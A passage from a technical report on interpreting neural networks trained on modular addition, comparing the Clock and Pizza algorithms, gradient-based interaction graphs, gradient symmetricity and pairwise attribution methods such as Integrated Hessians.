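The deletion tests are more independent evidence because they measure accuracy. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across attention in all five networks, but it needed fewer across the neurons in only three. It also tended to need slightly fewer features, though this varied a lot between networks.

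In the first network, 133 edges across attention and 82 across the neurons were enough. Each count is less than 1% of the 16,384 possible edges between two layers of 128 features. A variant that aligned every layer's axes with the final layer instead of the next one needed 131 and 82 edges.

These counts are still much higher than the exact formula's, which, with positions pooled, has four edges per frequency between the embedding and the coordinates of the sum, or 20 for five frequencies. The study did not compare its edge widths with widths derived from the formula, so it did not test the earlier prediction that addition and subtraction give the same widths.

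### Features that follow a single wave

Bushnaq and colleagues also checked whether each feature follows one wave. They counted how many of the ten most important features in each layer have a single Fourier term that explains more than 90% of the variance.

| Method | Network 0 | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 68 |
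| LIB | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 | 74 |

LIB's lead comes entirely from network 4. In the other four networks, PCA found 63 such features and LIB found 61, so using gradients to rotate the axes usually did not make the features cleaner. Two equally strong frequencies in the embedding could produce a result like network 4's, but the study does not report whether this happened.

The measure is also stricter than counting single-frequency features. For example, cos(wa) + cos(wb) has only one frequency, but it would fail the test because its variance is split equally between two Fourier terms. Sums like this are common after attention, where the activations in some networks are little more than the sum of the two embeddings.

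### Modules and frequencies

If the network processes each frequency separately, a good clustering should put each frequency in its own module. In the published example, the clustering mostly did this, and the most important frequencies were 49, 38 and 36. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked this network because its graph was the simplest of the five. They also tuned the clustering's resolution setting, γ, to 0.5 instead of the default 1, and a lower γ generally gives fewer, larger modules.

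The modules were less distinct in the other networks, and Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the clustering does not reliably achieve its goal. The logarithm in the edge weights may be part of the reason, because it gives weak connections between frequencies almost as much weight as strong ones within a frequency.

### Where the labels came from

The node labels list the largest terms from a Fourier transform of each feature's values, with each term's share of the variance. An example is "70% cos(7x + 7y) + 30% cos(31x + 31y)", where x and y are the operands. Bushnaq and colleagues used a product such as cos(x)·cos(y) where it gave a shorter description than two waves.

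They chose this transform because earlier studies had shown that such networks add numbers with sines and cosines. The transform does not use the edge scores.

We can separate the two contributions with a thought experiment, which is original to this report. The network receives its numbers as arbitrary symbols, so we could shuffle their names, calling 0 "58", 1 "7" and so on, without changing the trained network. The activations, derivatives, edge scores, deletion counts and modules would all stay the same. But the Fourier transform would now run through the numbers in the wrong order, so most labels would become long lists of unrelated waves, making the graph unreadable.

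The unlabelled graph alone shows which directions affect the output, how many connections the network needs and, in a favourable case, which features belong together. Labels are needed to see that a group of features concerns frequency 49, or that its members represent a sum of angles. Without them, there would also be no obvious reason to prefer γ = 0.5 to γ = 1, because only the labels show that the resulting modules match frequencies.

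The drawing also leaves out how the features support particular answers. Bushnaq and colleagues merged all 113 outputs into one node in their full graphs because the edges to them were roughly identical. In the exact formula, the edge from a cosine feature to the logit for c varies with |cos(wc)|, which a single output node cannot show.

### A gradient average that shows the order

*Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) found a pattern in averaged gradients without a Fourier transform, but the pattern too depended on the order of the numbers. The study used the average gradient outer product, which multiplies every pair of entries in an output's gradient for each input, sums the products over the outputs and averages the result over the data. LIB's second step analyses the same quantity at hidden layers. Mallinar and colleagues computed it at the input,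 which gives a table with a row and a column for every possible value of each operand.

The experiments mainly used kernel machines, which predict from similarities between examples and cannot learn features by themselves. Each round consisted of fitting the machine and then using the gradient table to transform the inputs for the next round. With modulus 61, accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for several rounds and then jumped to 100%.

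For addition and subtraction, the part of the table that links the two operands became striped, with each row matching the one above it shifted by one place. For multiplication and division, Mallinar and colleagues saw no obvious structure until they reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. They found similar stripes in fully connected neural networks.

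The full table preserves the signs of the gradient products and the links between operands, which an interaction graph with pooled positions omits. The stripes show that the model treats shifted inputs alike. But kernel machines given random tables with the same kind of stripes also learned modular arithmetic easily, so the stripes do not identify one set of frequencies or weights. Mallinar and colleagues needed a separate theoretical argument to connect the stripes to the Fourier algorithm.

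### Images and language models

Bushnaq and colleagues also tried LIB on networks with no known algorithm, starting with five small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in every layer of all five, and 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points.

In one classifier, a path of thick edges in the graph led the researchers to features that separate animals from vehicles. The direction in the final layer, used alone, ranked a random animal and a random vehicle correctly about 93% of the time, compared with about 95% for the whole network. When the researchers set the feature to the average value for the correct category, accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. The thick edges showed where to look, but the researchers needed the class names to interpret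 the feature and an intervention to check that interpretation.

In GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, deleting 80% to 95% of the edges in attention and neuron layers raised the loss by less than 0.1. The paper calls that threshold arbitrary and the increase relatively large. LIB allowed slightly more deletions than PCA, but the results were noisy. The remaining graph is still large, since two layers of 768 features have about 590,000 possible edges, of which between 30,000 and 118,000 would remain.

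Bushnaq and colleagues could make little sense of the remaining features, except for the first four, which track a token's position in the text. One marks the first position, one rises steadily and two oscillate. Position explains about 97% of their variance, and the graph correctly shows that the first two features strongly influence attention. As with modular addition, the researchers could interpret these features because they could plot them against a known quantity.

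For other features, they looked at text that produced high, low and intermediate values. One feature was highest on the first tokens of surnames and brand names, but it was also high on tokens that did not fit this description. Another responded most to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, which explained none of its intermediate values. They found no evidence of modules. LIB gave consistently sparser graphs than PCA in the attention and neuron layers of TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model than GPT-2. Even a similar improvement in GPT-2 would not have been enough for their purposes.

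Bushnaq and colleagues summarize the work as "mostly a negative result". A commenter asked whether saturated attention weights had kept the gradients from showing important connections. The replier thought this was unlikely because averaging gradients along a path from a baseline had given similar results. Their best guess was that language models represent more features than they have dimensions, which LIB rules out from the start.

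### Later work

Nobody seems to have repeated the modular addition experiment since, but several later methods drop LIB's limit on the number of features. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one sparse autoencoder on the input of a neuron layer and another on its output, with a penalty on large derivatives between their features. In Pythia language models, the penalty made connections between features much sparser than with ordinary autoencoders, and the features were about as interpretable. The connections were also sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, which suggests the method detects some structure that training creates.

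Farnik and colleagues found that the output features depend almost linearly on the input features. A derivative therefore predicts the effect of larger changes too, so it comes close to describing what the connection computes. Modular addition is harder to describe this way, because the derivative with respect to one operand's wave changes with the other operand.

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) uses gradients with respect to a model's weights instead of its activations. It computes the gradient of the difference between the model's output on one input and a reference output, then looks for directions in weight space that strongly affect this difference for some inputs and hardly affect it for others.

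In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces, allowing more pieces than a matrix has rows or columns. They still used gradient attributions to connect the pieces in a graph. To find out what a piece does, they looked at the text on which the model needs it and at its interactions with other pieces. They traced these connections by hand for a few behaviours, such as choosing between "his" and "her" and closing a bracket.

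## Can gradients tell two algorithms for the same task apart?

Interaction graphs did not reveal which formula a modular addition network had learned, but gradients can also serve the more modest purpose of checking a formula someone already has in mind. Zhong and colleagues used them this way on two one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention weights, so its attention layer could only add the two operands' embeddings. Both learned the task. The Clock algorithm has to multiply features of a by features of b, and Zhong and colleagues regarded attention as the part that does this. They concluded that the network with constant attention used another method, the Pizza algorithm.

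### The Pizza algorithm

For a single frequency, the algorithm has four steps.

1. Look up the points (cos(wa), sin(wa)) and (cos(wb), sin(wb)), as in the Clock.

2. Average them. By the standard identities for sums of cosines and sines, the average is

   cos(w(a−b)/2)·(cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

3. Double the angle of this point and keep its distance from the centre:

   |cos(w(a−b)/2)|·(cos(w(a+b)), sin(w(a+b)))

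4. Compare the result with the position of every candidate c:

   logit for c = |cos(w(a−b)/2)|·cos(w(a+b−c))

The average in step 2 is the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers on the dial. The table lists the midpoints for the six pairs of numbers that add up to 5 on a twelve-hour clock.

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 75° | 0.966 |
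| 1 + 4 | 75° | 0.707 |
| 12 + 5 | 75° | 0.259 |
| 11 + 6 | 255° | 0.259 |
| 10 + 7 | 255° | 0.707 |
| 9 + 8 | 255° | 0.966 |

All six midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Doubling 75° gives 150°, the position of 5, and doubling 255° gives 510°, which is one full turn past 150° and so the same position. Every answer has its own line, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices of the disc, like pizza slices.

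Step 3 needs a nonlinear operation, but an absolute value is enough. The function |cos t| − |sin t| stays within 0.17 of cos 2t, so two absolute values give a fair approximation to each coordinate. In trained networks, larger groups of ReLU neurons carry out this step together.

The Pizza's logit differs from the Clock's mainly by the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. Zhong and colleagues prove that this factor is hard to avoid once a network has added the embeddings. Any weighted sum of cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) that treats a and b alike equals cos(w(a−b)/2) times some function of a + b. They therefore identify the Pizza by how its logits depend on a − b rather than by a particular arrangement of neurons.

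### Numbers on opposite sides of the dial

The algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. On the twelve-hour clock, the midpoints for 1 + 7, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 are all at the centre, although the answers are 8, 10 and 12. With a prime modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. For modulus 59, the factor can fall to 0.027, so the right answer has almost no lead over the others.

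Using several circles helps because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another. The three main circles in the network with constant attention had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. If the operands differ by 26, the factors for these circles are 0.027, 0.53 and 0.34, so the network can still compute the answer from the second and third circles.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles in the embedding. With one circle, the network with constant attention got 32.8% of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b. With the first six principal components, which they count as three circles, it got 91.4% right. The network with ordinary attention needs only three circles to get every pair right, and with one circle its accuracy showed no such dependence on a − b.

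The network with constant attention also had three weaker circles, each at twice the frequency of a main one. Doubling the frequency brings opposite points together, so these circles are most useful where the main ones fail. Their contribution to the logit for c is

−cos(w(a−b))·cos(w(a+b−c))

where w is the frequency of the main circle. For opposite numbers, −cos(w(a−b)) is 1, so the extra circle supports the right answer at full strength. For equal numbers it is −1, and the extra circle works against the right answer, but there the main circle is at its strongest.

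Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles matter mostly early in training. Removing one after 600 epochs lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%, while removing all three from the finished network lowered it only from 100% to 99.7%. They do not explain why accuracy without the three circles is so much higher than the 91.4% for six principal components.

### Two measurements

The first test compares how a logit responds to the two operands. For a pair (a, b) and a candidate answer c, we take the gradients of c's logit with respect to the embeddings of a and b. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Gradient symmetricity is the average of this similarity over many choices of a, b and c.

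Zhong and colleagues point out that the Clock's two gradients generally differ and that the Pizza's are the same. The exact values below are original calculations. For the Clock, the gradients with respect to the two operands' coordinates are

for a: (cos(w(c−b)), sin(w(c−b)))

for b: (cos(w(c−a)), sin(w(c−a)))

Both have length 1, so their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them. That angle is w(c−b) − w(c−a) = w(a−b), which gives

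similarity = cos(w(a−b))

The similarity does not depend on the candidate c. It is 1 when a = b, negative when the numbers are on opposite sides of the dial, and zero on average over all pairs. With several frequencies, it is a weighted average of such cosines, so it also averages zero.

For the Pizza, write x and y for the two points and m = (x + y)/2 for their midpoint. The logit Q depends on the operands only through m, so by the chain rule

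∂Q/∂x = ½·∂Q/∂m = ∂Q/∂y

The gradients are identical and the similarity is 1 for every pair.

The second test, distance irrelevance, uses no gradients. It measures how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b. We compute the standard deviation of this logit for each difference, average these values, and divide by the standard deviation over all pairs. A result of 0 means that the difference determines the logit, and a result near 1 means that the difference hardly helps to predict it.

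| | Exact Clock | Exact Pizza | Trained, ordinary attention | Trained, constant attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0 | 1 | 0.3336 | 0.9937 |
| Distance irrelevance | undefined | 0 | 0.85 | 0.17 |

For the exact Clock, the right answer has the same logit for every pair, so both standard deviations are zero and distance irrelevance is undefined. The 0.85 therefore describes how the trained network departs from the Clock formula. Random noise in the logits would also give a value near 1, so a high value is evidence against the Pizza but doesn't show that the network multiplies as the Clock does.

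Zhong and colleagues estimated the gradient symmetricity at 0.3336, well above the Clock's value of zero. They used only 100 random triples, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference. With that many triples, the standard error would be about 0.07 for an exact Clock with one frequency, and smaller with more frequencies.

The gap may arise because the network partly adds the embeddings. If each operand's gradient consists of a part common to both operands and a part that follows the Clock, the overall similarity is roughly the common part's share of the squared gradient length, because the Clock parts have an average similarity of zero. That share would be about a third here. A network that used the Clock at some frequencies and the Pizza at others would also get an intermediate value, and Zhong and colleagues think such hybrids may exist, so the average can't be used to distinguish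 the two explanations.

The 0.9937 is weak evidence about what the network has learned. A network with constant attention receives little besides the sum of the embeddings, so its two gradients must be nearly equal whichever algorithm it uses. They can differ slightly because the second operand's embedding also has a path around the attention layer.

A wider network gives better evidence. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024, eight times the usual. After several tries, they found one with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. Its attention could have treated the operands differently, so training must have produced the symmetry.

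### From constant to ordinary attention

To see when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks between the two extremes. They replaced each head's attention matrix M with

αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a matrix of ones and α is the attention rate. At α = 1 the network has ordinary attention, and at α = 0 its attention is constant. (Yip and colleagues state the scale the other way round.)

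In one-layer networks of width 128, both measurements changed from Pizza-like to Clock-like values as the attention rate rose. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as a Pizza if its gradient symmetricity was above 98% or, in a separate analysis, if its distance irrelevance was below 0.6. The attention rate at the transition rose almost linearly with width. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention, because each attention weight is a single number, however many dimensions the vectors have.

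These results cover only networks whose embeddings form clean circles, which were 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The other networks' embeddings looked like lines or more complicated curves. McCracken and colleagues later reproduced such curves and found that they appear when a plot pairs two principal components with different frequencies.

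The algorithm can also change during training. In one network with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and then gradually faded.

### How well each formula fits the logits

Zhong and colleagues also fitted both formulas to the logits of the network with constant attention, keeping one circle at a time and using every input pair and every candidate answer. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%.

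The Clock formula does this well because the two formulas overlap. They differ only by the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which has an average of 2/π and an average square of ½. The share of the Pizza's variance that the Clock formula can explain is therefore

(2/π)² / ½ = 8/π² ≈ 0.81

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, found the same figure in both directions on artificial logits. So a good fit to one formula is weak evidence unless the other formula fits clearly worse.

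The formula that fits a network's logits better can describe the wrong algorithm. Yip and colleagues fitted the Clock and Pizza formulas to the complete logits of a network with constant attention, without isolating any circles. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the Pizza formula only 86%, although constant attention cannot do the multiplication that the Clock algorithm uses.

Yip and colleagues traced the puzzle to weaker frequencies inside the neurons. The second-strongest frequency in a neuron's input is usually twice the main one, and it contributes to the logits in the same form as the extra circles described above. When they kept only the contribution of the absolute-value part of ReLU, the ranking reversed, with 99% for the Pizza formula and 85% for the Clock.

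An original calculation shows that a modest correction is enough. If the doubled frequency has a relative strength of 0.42, the factor in front of cos(w(a+b−c)) becomes

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| − 0.42·cos(w(a−b))

This varies only between 0.42 and 0.72, while the Pizza's factor varies between 0 and 1. The Clock formula would then explain about 99% of the variance and the Pizza formula about 82%, close to what Yip and colleagues measured.

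The correction could also make distance irrelevance misleading, because it removes most of the dependence on a − b. It would not affect gradient symmetricity, since the network still uses only the sum of the embeddings. When the two measurements conflict, Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a Pizza and use symmetric gradients to rule out a Clock.

### What attribution scores would show

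Attribution scores depend on the size of the gradients, which gradient symmetricity ignores, so they could offer another way to tell the two algorithms apart. In the Clock, integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives each operand ½ of the correct answer's logit, for every pair of operands. We derive the corresponding scores for the Pizza here.

Let r be the distance of the midpoint m from the centre and θ its angle. The Pizza's logit is then

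Q = r·cos(2θ − wc)

Doubling both embeddings doubles r and leaves θ unchanged, so Q doubles too. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to the embeddings, and integrated gradients equals gradient times activation.

For the right answer, 2θ and wc are the same angle, up to full turns. As in the Clock, the gradient then points straight outwards, so the gradient with respect to m is the unit vector m/r. Half of this gradient goes to each operand, which gives

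score of a = ½·(x·m)/r

Since x·m = ½(1 + cos(w(a−b))) = cos²(w(a−b)/2) = r², the score is r/2:

score of a = score of b = ½|cos(w(a−b)/2)|

In addition modulo 12, the Pizza algorithm gives each operand a gradient attribution of 0.483 for 2 + 3 and 0.129 for 12 + 5. The Clock algorithm gives each operand 0.5 in every case.

The scores separate the algorithms, but only if a researcher thinks to plot them against a − b. By completeness, the two scores add up to the right answer's logit, so plotting the logit would show the same pattern without any gradients. Averaging over all pairs would hide the pattern and leave only a difference in size. Each score's root mean square is 0.5 for the Clock and about 0.354 for the Pizza, and a network could offset that difference with larger output weights.

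Gradient scores for a wrong answer show how its logit is split between the two operands, which the logit alone does not. In the Clock, the split is always equal. For 4 + 2 and the wrong candidate 5, the Clock's logit is 0.866 and each operand gets 0.433. The Pizza's logit is 0.75, of which 4 gets 0.125 and 2 gets 0.625. The Pizza's split is unequal because lengthening the vector for 2 moves the midpoint towards 2, which moves the doubled angle from 6 towards 5, while lengthening the vector for 4 moves the doubled angle away from 5.

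Gradient times activation is another way to tell the Clock from the Pizza. Its scores add up to twice the logit in the Clock and to the logit itself in the Pizza, because scaling up both embeddings by 1% raises the Clock's logit by about 2% and the Pizza's by 1%.

All these tests start from known formulas. Zhong and colleagues knew the Clock formula, worked out that its gradients should be asymmetric, and found a network whose gradients were symmetric. That ruled out the Clock for this network. The symmetric gradients also suggested that the network adds its inputs first, but they did not show what it does with the sum. The researchers got the angle-doubling step from a geometric idea, which they then checked against the logits.

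The results of such tests depend on which algorithms are considered. If the Clock and the Pizza are the only candidates, a network that uses a third algorithm can give contradictory results. For example, if a network averages the embeddings and its neurons square their inputs, as in the simplified model of He and colleagues, its logit is proportional to cos²(w(a−b)/2)·cos(w(a+b−c)). The gradients are symmetric, as in the Pizza, but gradient times activation adds up to twice the logit, as in the Clock.

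### Are these really two algorithms?

Later work disputes the contrast itself. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs on addition modulo 59 and found that a typical neuron's input is the sum of a wave in a and a wave of the same frequency in b. If the two waves have the same phase, the neuron responds to the sum of the embeddings, as in the Pizza algorithm. If their phases differ, it can respond differently to the two operands.

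The phases usually matched in transformers with constant attention, and nearly as often in transformers with ordinary attention. They differed widely only in the fourth design, a network without attention that receives the two embeddings side by side. The first-layer representations in both kinds of transformer usually formed a filled disc, as the midpoints do in the Pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of attention lead to essentially the same algorithm.

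They also recomputed the two measurements of Zhong and colleagues, using all 205,379 triples for gradient symmetricity, and found that neither always tells constant from ordinary attention. They compared the designs with a statistical distance that is near zero when two sets of measurements have the same distribution. Between constant and ordinary attention, this distance was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity. Between constant attention and the side-by-side design, it was 1.23 and 1.35. The gradients therefore differ more between constant and ordinary attention than the overlap between individual networks suggests.

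Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used twice as many neurons as the standard networks of Zhong and colleagues, and much weaker weight decay. But Zhong and colleagues' published Clock network also seems to do little more than add the embeddings before its neurons, which is hard to reconcile with strongly asymmetric gradients. A possible explanation is that two networks can behave identically on every real input and still have different gradients.

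McCracken and colleagues argue that the two algorithms are the same at a more abstract level. They compare the networks' computation to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number's remainders for several moduli, no two of which share a factor greater than 1, determine its remainder for their product. For example, a number that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 leaves 10 when divided by 91. A prime modulus can't be split into smaller factors, but each frequency can still narrow the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on its dial. Together, several frequencies leave one candidate.

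To test this, McCracken and colleagues fitted simple waves to the inputs of first-layer neurons in fully connected networks and in both kinds of transformer. In many of the training settings, replacing the neurons with these fits left accuracy at 100%. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, networks of every design tended to use frequencies that share a factor with it, as the comparison suggests.

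This account describes how a whole network narrows down its answer, and it allows for different computations within each frequency. McCracken and colleagues say that networks can share the overall strategy while their mechanisms vary. Their argument does not make the Clock and Pizza formulas equivalent, because only the Pizza formula has a factor that depends on a − b.

The claim that trained attention produces a clean Clock has held up least well. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention as a weak nonlinearity, which leaves most of the multiplication to the neurons. In the public network of Nanda and colleagues, attention likewise does only part of the multiplication. So trained transformers may differ mainly in how much of the multiplication happens before the neurons.

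Researchers still use the distinction. *The Discrete-Log Clock* cites the Clock and the Pizza as separate algorithms and also cites the work that unifies them. Sager and colleagues used distance irrelevance to check whether different training methods lead to different algorithms in fully connected networks with modulus 31. It was between 0.97 and 0.99 for every method that generalised. Adding Pizza terms to the Clock formula raised the explained variance by at most 0.12 percentage points, compared with 19 points for artificial Pizza logits.

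This is good evidence that their networks do not use the Pizza algorithm. However, the Clock formula explained only 42% to 68% of the variance in the logits for all but one of the training methods. Ruling out the Pizza therefore still left much of these networks' output without a formula.

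## What must be added to attribution scores to obtain the function?

Attribution scores for single components leave out how the operands combine. Researchers could try to fill this gap with scores for pairs of components, a better basis, a record of how the scores vary with the inputs, and a test of whether the resulting formula can replace part of the network. Because the algorithm for modular addition is known, we can check what each of these contributes.

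### Scores for pairs of components

Differentiating xy with respect to x and then y gives 1 for all inputs. This mixed second derivative measures how much a small change in one component alters the effect of another.

For the Clock, an original calculation gives the following mixed second derivatives of the logit for candidate c.

| | cos(wb) | sin(wb) |
|---|---|---|
| cos(wa) | cos(wc) | sin(wc) |
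| sin(wa) | sin(wc) | −cos(wc) |

All other second derivatives are zero, and these four do not depend on a or b. If we multiply each of the four by its two coordinates and add the results, we get the logit, so four constants determine the logit for c on every pair of operands.

The constants also distinguish addition from subtraction. For subtraction, the top right entry becomes −sin(wc) and the bottom right entry becomes cos(wc). The determinant of the table (the product of the main diagonal entries minus the product of the other two) is −1 for addition and 1 for subtraction. Rotating the sine and cosine axes doesn't change the determinant if both operands use the same axes, as they do when they share an embedding table.

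Mixed second derivatives also distinguish R from the right answer's logit. The two functions have the same first-order scores, but R has no interactions, so all of its mixed second derivatives are zero.

These results require the signed derivatives. If we multiply them by the activations and take the root mean square, as in an interaction graph, each position in the table again has the same score for addition and subtraction.

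In some networks, researchers can read the pair table directly from the weights. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) studies layers that multiply weighted sums of their inputs instead of applying ReLU. It uses the eigenvectors of the pair table to rewrite each output as a weighted sum of squares. For the Clock logit, the weights on the squares would be ½, ½, −½ and −½, and they would be the same for subtraction. The tasks differ in their eigenvectors, which specify what gets squared.

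### Corners instead of curves

Second derivatives do not reveal the interaction between the operands in a ReLU network with constant attention, even if the network adds them correctly. The neurons apply ReLU to weighted sums of the embeddings, so the logits are piecewise linear in the embeddings. Their second derivatives are zero within each piece and undefined where the pieces meet.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, deal with this by replacing ReLU with SoftPlus, a similar curve with a rounded corner, without retraining the network. They then compute Integrated Hessians, which apply integrated gradients twice. The method first computes the score of component i, treats that score as a new function of the inputs, and computes how much component j contributes to it. For two different components and a baseline of zero, the pair score is

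xᵢxⱼ · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ, with the derivative taken at αβx

The scores for all pairs, including each component paired with itself, add up to the change in the output.

Integrated Hessians can reveal effects that integrated gradients misses, as in a network that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give 0, and integrated gradients assigns zero to each input in both cases. Integrated Hessians also gives all zeros for (0, 0), but for (1, 1) it gives positive individual effects and a negative interaction that cancels them. A plain second derivative at (1, 1) would miss these effects because the trained network is flat there.

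For modular addition, the interaction score depends on the amount of smoothing. With inputs 2 and 3, the operands contribute 0.433 and 0.5 to the input of the neuron with phase 270° from the earlier eight-neuron example. An original calculation using SoftPlus with a sharpness of 10, the value Janizek and colleagues use in an illustration, assigns about 6% of the neuron's output to the interaction between the operands. At a sharpness of 100, which is closer to ReLU, the share falls to about 1.4%, and it approaches zero as sharpness increases further. The neuron's output hardly changes, so the interaction score mostly reflects the researcher's choice of smoothing.

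### Finite changes

We can avoid derivatives by comparing the network's outputs on different inputs. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in a post on work done mostly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, split a function into its average, the effect of each input alone and the effect of each combination. If the two operands vary independently, the interaction is

f(a, b) − (average over a) − (average over b) + (average over both)

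where the average over a keeps b fixed, and the reverse. For f = xy, this equals x minus its average, times y minus its average. The method works for ReLU networks because it needs only their outputs.

They warn that researchers who do not measure interactions are assuming there are none. As a check that takes little compute, they suggest removing several components together and comparing the effect with the sum of the separate effects. In the Clock formula, removing either operand lowers the right answer's logit by 1, and removing both also lowers it by only 1, so the operands must interact.

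Averaged over either operand, the Clock's logit for a fixed candidate is zero. The operands therefore have no effects of their own, and the whole logit is interaction. For the Pizza, an original calculation gives the operands individual effects of

(2/(3π))·cos(w(2a−c)) and (2/(3π))·cos(w(2b−c))

Together they account for 16/(9π²), or about 18%, of the logit's variance. Finite changes can therefore distinguish the two formulas, but the interaction term is still a table with one number for every pair of operands. The table shows that the operands interact but doesn't give a rule for how.

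The size of an interaction also depends on the definition. For the function xy at x = 3 and y = 2, where both variables average zero, the decomposition of MacLeod and colleagues assigns all 6 to the interaction. Integrated Hessians assigns 3 to the interaction and 1.5 to each factor alone, although neither factor has any effect when the other is zero.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) uses another measure. It keeps random subsets of a model's features and calculates the share of the variation in behaviour that a sum of individual effects leaves unexplained. If the output is the product of two features, and we keep each with probability one half and otherwise set it to zero, that share is one third. Interaction therefore accounts for all, half or a third of the same product, depending on the method.

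The amount of computation is another limitation. A layer with 128 features has 8,128 pairs, and one with 1,536 has more than a million. *H-Sets* (2026), which studies image classifiers, notes that Integrated Hessians takes a lot of computation and that some game-theoretic methods are impractical for images because they go through subsets of the inputs.

### The right basis

The four constants appear only if we already describe the operands by their sines and cosines. The network's own inputs are the two lists of 113 entries that encode the operands. If we differentiate the Clock's logit with respect to entry i of the first list and entry j of the second, we get

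Σ α·cos(w(i+j−c))

In this basis, each pair score is the logit for c when the operands are i and j. The scores for one candidate c form a 113 by 113 table of 12,769 numbers, and we could get the same table by running the network on every pair.

A Fourier transform along both axes of the table leaves only 20 nonzero numbers, four for each of the five key frequencies. They are the constants from the small table above, each multiplied by its frequency's weight α. Nanda and colleagues found these 20 components by transforming the logits, without computing any derivatives, so the compression comes from the Fourier basis.

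Modular multiplication shows how much the basis matters. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) was one of the studies that found all frequencies in use, and it did not attempt a full formula for its multiplication networks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* used the same design and training settings as Nanda and colleagues, and measured how much clearer the pattern becomes with the transform suited to multiplication.

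That transform first orders the numbers by their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 starting from 3⁰ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁶, which is 1. The exponents add like hours on a six-hour clock. The number 3 also generates all the nonzero remainders modulo 113, so their exponents add like hours on a 112-hour clock.

| Measurement | Ordinary order | Order of the exponents |
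|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's spectrum | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 if a few dominate. The network and its weights are the same in both columns. A researcher who used only the ordinary transform would conclude that multiplication needs a much more complicated algorithm than addition.

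The pattern also appeared for ten primes from 59 to 113, with four to seven key frequencies for each prime. For modulus 113, it appeared in about 80% of networks trained from different random starts, so other solutions may exist.

At least for the exact formula, we can find this order with a singular value decomposition instead of trying every possibility, which would be hopeless because 112 numbers have about 10¹⁸² orders. Suppose someone has shuffled the names of the numbers in an addition network. The decomposition of the 113 by 113 table still finds two equally strong directions for each frequency. If we plot the numbers with those directions as axes, they lie evenly spaced on a circle, and going round the circle recovers their order, up to the frequency's step size. This works if the frequencies have different weights, since otherwise the decomposition may mix them.

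The same method should work for multiplication, though not at every frequency. The key frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Because 2, 8 and 56 share a factor with 112, each of them puts several numbers at the same point on the circle. Frequency 56 has only two points, which separate the squares modulo 113 from the other numbers. Only frequency 47 gives every number its own point.

A program could therefore find the order without any information about powers, but someone would still have to think of looking for circles and recognise that neighbours on the circle differ by a constant factor.

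### Scores as functions of the inputs

*Higher-order feature attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) treats an attribution score as a function of the inputs instead of a single number. Attribution then turns one function into several others, and applying it repeatedly gives scores for pairs, triples and larger groups of inputs. For pairs, the result is the same as Integrated Hessians.

They tested this on data generated from a known formula with added noise:

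3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈

After a statistical model was fitted to 500 samples, attribution scores for single inputs, pairs and triples correctly showed which inputs appear together in the formula. However, the formula suits the method because it contains only sums and products of a few separate inputs.

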